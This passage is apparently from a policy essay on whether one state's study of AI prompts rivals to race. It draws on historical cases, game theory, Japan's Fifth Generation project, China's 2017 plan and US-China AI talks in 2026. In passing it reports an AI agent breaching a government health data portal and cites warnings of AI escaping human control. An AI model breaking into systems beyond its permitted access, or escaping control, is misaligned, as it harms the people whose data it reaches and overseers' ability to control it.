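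These two cases can't establish a rule. Historians know them well partly because the secrets came out, so a discovery that a state suppressed permanently would be missing from any such list. Other fields might suggest different lessons. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* mentions the American controls on genetic engineering experiments from 1976, which had a different purpose. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project would raise questions about rivalry more than secrecy.

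Some lessons still apply to AI because the same mechanisms exist there. Restrictions are difficult to word, because vague ones are hard to obey and precise ones can reveal what the state wants to hide. The NSA faced this problem with Hellman, and American officials face it now with their secret threshold for "covered" models. States that can't stop publication can still influence research through grants and standards, where their reasons are less visible. It is also hard to predict which work will matter. The Berkeley physicists of 1940 did not realise what their own paper revealed, and the NSA's reviewers did not foresee what Rivest's grant would lead to.

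The NSA's review of cryptography papers would be especially hard to copy for AI. Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography had few researchers, few troublesome papers and an agency that understood the subject. AI has far more researchers and many more uses, so a similar office would need either a large technical staff or a narrow subject, such as ways to disable a model's safeguards.

Szilard's concern for young physicists is easier to act on. A doctoral student who withholds an AI finding may lose a job to someone who publishes it, while a famous professor loses little. Journals or state institutes could record the date of a withheld result, as Weisskopf proposed in 1939, and employers could accept that record as evidence of good work. The journals or institutes would also need to set a deadline for deciding whether to publish. Otherwise, they could forget a cautious researcher's paper,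 as Blackett did with four papers.

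## Whether one state's study of AI leads others to follow

When one government starts to study AI as a strategic technology, its rivals may feel that they have to respond. The argument that study leads to racing has five steps:

1. A state begins to study AI as a strategic technology.
2. Its rivals notice.
3. They take this as a sign that the state wants an advantage over them.
4. They invest more in their own AI, or share less of it.
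5. Researchers in all these countries have to work faster and in greater secrecy.

The reasoning comes from the "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. The steps one state takes to protect itself can make others feel less safe. If they can't tell defence from preparation for attack, they assume the worst and arm themselves, which alarms the first state.

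### Where the argument is weak

"Study" can mean a threat assessment, a test of a model or a billion-pound weapons programme. Rivals mostly see the weapons programmes, because they are large and governments like to announce them. A race that began with drone purchases would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of studying AI.

Rivals may also never notice the study and may instead be responding to a new American model, which anyone can read about the day a company releases it.

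Even a rival that notices another state's study of AI has no obvious reason to feel threatened. Estonia's intelligence service tested DeepSeek to protect Estonians, and Chinese officials are unlikely to have seen the test as a bid for supremacy. Jervis's point applies more strongly to cyber tests, because learning how a model breaks into networks helps with both defence and attack.

States that feel threatened can respond in ways other than racing. Negele and colleagues write that whether to race is a policy choice and "not a law of nature". The clearest recent example of states following one another is in AI testing. After Britain founded a testing institute in 2023, other governments copied it and then agreed to develop common methods. But the imitation was uneven. In late 2025 Germany still had no such institute, and the EU's AI Office had started with €46 million, less than half the British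 institute's initial funding.

Commercial competition already pushes researchers towards speed and secrecy. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by experts who disagree about much, Miles Brundage argues that companies are already cutting corners on safety to beat each other. State rivalry didn't start this, but it might make it worse.

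### Securitisation

In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars associated with Copenhagen developed a theory of how a subject becomes a matter of security, a process they called securitisation. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers something people value. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can justify measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The declaration alone is only an attempt at securitisation, because the audience may not be persuaded.

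By this standard, MI5's 2025 warning about AI that escapes human control was at most an attempt, because McCallum asked for no exceptional powers. The American order that shut foreigners out of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was an exceptional measure, but members of Congress from both parties asked for the facts behind it, so officials had acted before persuading everyone.

The theory helps explain how an assessment written for a few officials can come to support a race, because a politician can quote it to an audience that will never see its caveats. It can't show whether the threat is real, since the same steps occur when a government responds to a true warning. Governments can also reverse the process and return a subject to ordinary politics. The international network of AI institutes moved a little in that direction when it adopted a more technical name.

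### A game with two states

Simple game theory shows when studying AI would lead states to race and when it would lead them to hold back. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race for advanced AI or hold back. Each cell below gives the outcome's value to A, then its value to B. The numbers are invented.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

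States A and B both prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 4 to each, perhaps because a rushed system could fail dangerously. The worst outcome for each, worth 0, is to hold back while the other races. Racing is worth 3 to a state if the other holds back and 2 if both race. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If each state is only 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back, both will race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

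Study can help by changing what A believes. Suppose A's analysts find good evidence that B has no large project under way, and A's confidence that B will hold back rises from 60 to 85 per cent. Restraint is now worth 3.4 to A and racing 2.85, so A holds back.

But B may draw conclusions from the fact that A is studying AI. Suppose B is 80 per cent sure that A will hold back, and then A opens an AI assessment centre. If every state that plans to race opens such a centre, and 40 per cent of other states do too, then by Bayes' rule B's confidence falls to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.20), or 62 per cent, and B races. If 90 per cent of other states open one, B's confidence falls only to 78 per cent, and B holds back. The first few centres are therefore the most likely to cause alarm. Now that many countries have one, a new centre reveals very little about its owner's intentions.

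Study can also change the payoffs. If A's analysts conclude that a lone winner would dominate the world, racing alone might be worth 5 to A instead of 3. Racing is then better for A whatever B does, so reassurance about B makes no difference. If both states see the payoffs this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. The analysts' conclusions may therefore matter more than whether rivals notice their work.

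Serious arguments suggest the higher figure is wrong. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at an acceptable cost. James Fearon, in the collection with Kreps and Brundage, doubts that AGI would allow a reliable first strike against a nuclear power, since nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons.

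Real governments contain rival departments and make these choices repeatedly, so the game can't predict what any of them will do.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the responses to it

Japan announced its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1981 and opened a research institute for it in Tokyo in April 1982. The project aimed to build new kinds of computer that could run intelligent software. Garvey (2020) argues in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* that the announcement "sparked a global AI arms race" that lasted more than a decade. Britain and the United States both started large programmes in 1983.

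| Programme | Budget | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, from 1982 | About £330 million planned over ten years, according to the British press at the time | New hardware and intelligent software | Widely remembered as a failure, though it had planned no commercial products |
| Alvey, Britain, from 1983 | £350 million over five years | To keep the British computer industry competitive | Shrank from 1988 and gave way to other schemes |
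| Strategic Computing, United States, from 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | Machine intelligence, with military uses such as a self-driving land vehicle | Faded out by 1993 |

The evidence that one state's programme led another to start its own is unusually good for Britain. In *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (1983), John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee behind the British programme, presents the government's decision to set it up as a response to Japan's. Of the £350 million, the state paid £200 million and industry £150 million, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). If the press figure for Japan was right, Britain planned to spend £70 million a year, while the Japanese project cost £33 million a year.

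British companies and academics also had their own reasons to want the money. In a thesis on how the decision came about, Keliher lists a programme proposed at a workshop in Abingdon in January 1982, months before the committee reported. That July a minister told MPs that British support for this kind of research was "rather fragmentary" (Hansard (1982)), a problem that existed whatever Japan did. The government later said it had set up the committee at the industry's request, amid concern about "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard (1983)). Japan's plan probably determined when Britain acted and how much it spent, but the demand for a programme was partly domestic.

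Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes the American Strategic Computing programme as following Japan's lead. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck had warned in a 1983 book that the United States was in deep trouble if it did not respond. Feigenbaum led one of the main American AI groups, so a large national programme was likely to benefit his field.

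The case supports the claim that rivals invest, but only up to a point, because Japan had announced a ten-year programme, and a threat assessment would have been far less alarming. The Japanese project was civilian and open to foreigners, but it still caused alarm, and the American response came from a military research agency. The alarm didn't lead to general secrecy, at least in Britain, where the Alvey programme paid companies and universities to do research together before they competed with products.

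The race also ended without a crisis. *Alvey Programme* dates the decline in British funding to 1988, and *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of the American programme, has a chapter on its "disappearance". Governments lose interest in a race when the technology disappoints. That is less likely now, because companies already earn large sums from AI.

### China's plan of 2017

A popular account of China's national AI plan begins with AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind that beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The White House published reports on AI that October and December. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's best player, and in July the State Council issued the plan.

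The order of events fits the claim that AlphaGo and the American reports prompted the plan, but it also fits many other explanations. Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year plan for AI in May 2016, five months before the first White House report, so the reports can't have started Chinese policy on AI, though they may have made the later plan more ambitious. The later plan mentioned that other leading countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, so rivalry was part of the official case for it.

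If the AlphaGo matches prompted the plan, China was responding to a company's technical advance. Only the reports were a state's study of AI, so the plan is an example of one state following another's study only if the reports prompted it. A timeline can't show which of the two mattered to the people who wrote the plan, but their drafts or recollections could.

### Rivalry as an argument in 2025 and 2026

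Officials still use rivals' progress in AI to justify pursuing their own. In a letter of June 2026, for example, British defence leaders set out plans to adopt AI and promised to keep assessing adversaries' AI. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

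Bessent was responding to what Chinese models can do, and he did not mention any Chinese study of AI. He also thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips, so a government may want to keep racing even if it believes it is well ahead. Negele and colleagues point out that Chinese officials talk less about winning and more about economic benefits. The researchers also cite critics who fear that talk of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If American officials act on the belief that China is racing, Chinese officials may decide that they have to race too.

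### The talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which otherwise match closely. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

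Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

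Such a channel depends on state study of AI, because a government needs experts who understand the models to detect the incidents it reports and to judge a rival's reports. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Each country would need to test models itself to have any practice to share.

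Rivalry continued alongside the diplomacy. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Two Chinese ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new limits would test the recent improvement in relations between the two countries. The restrictions could matter more to Chinese researchers who rent computing power abroad than anything the leaders said.

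At the meeting, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent went further the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the same briefing, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips.

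A promise to involve humans is easy to make if neither army wants to hand over such decisions, and it is very hard to check, so the talks are weak evidence of restraint. They are better evidence that rivals can cooperate, because the two main competitors agreed to share some information while they were still in dispute over chips. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve together.

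### Can better information calm states down?

Sarah Kreps offers an opposing view in the RAND and Perry World House collection, arguing that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals can do or what they intend. Between 1945 and 1962, she points out, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If governments could follow each other's progress in AI, they would have less reason to panic. She thinks that faster development could be safer if it is visible.

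Brundage, by contrast, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. But he wants states to verify one another's safety standards, so both he and Kreps need governments to understand AI well.

Kreps's argument depends heavily on her assumption that key governments can see signs of progress such as test results and the scale of training. She admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secret. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspection would be difficult because civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so an inspector would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, to make military systems recognisable. Kreps suggests monitoring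 computing power and energy use, which is less intrusive but can't show what the computing is for.

Recent events offer little support for the idea that governments become calmer as they learn more about AI. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies sounded more alarmed than French officials, who had less access to the newest models, and American officials restricted Fable 5 even though their own testers had reportedly praised its safeguards. However, well-informed officials may have been alarmed because the danger was real.

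### Evidence that would decide between the two views

Internal papers would be the best evidence, as they were for fission. Minutes showing that Chinese officials asked for money because Britain had opened an AI centre would support the argument that study leads to racing. If the officials cited only new models from American companies, that would count against it.

Researchers could also watch how rivals respond to published tests. American and British testers reported on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. If such reports provoke rivals, Chinese companies would probably release fewer open models or publish less about them. If the reports inform rivals, Chinese testers would probably publish comparable results or ask to agree on methods. Once the incident channel is running, researchers could watch whether a government that receives a report offers help or imposes new restrictions.

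Budgets could also help show whether rivals are reacting to a state, if researchers compare those rivals with countries that have no quarrel with it. Suppose a state opens an AI institute and its rivals raise their spending on military AI by 20 per cent over the next two years. If countries with no reason to fear the state raised theirs by 18 per cent over the same period, rivalry could account for at most 2 percentage points of the rivals' increase.
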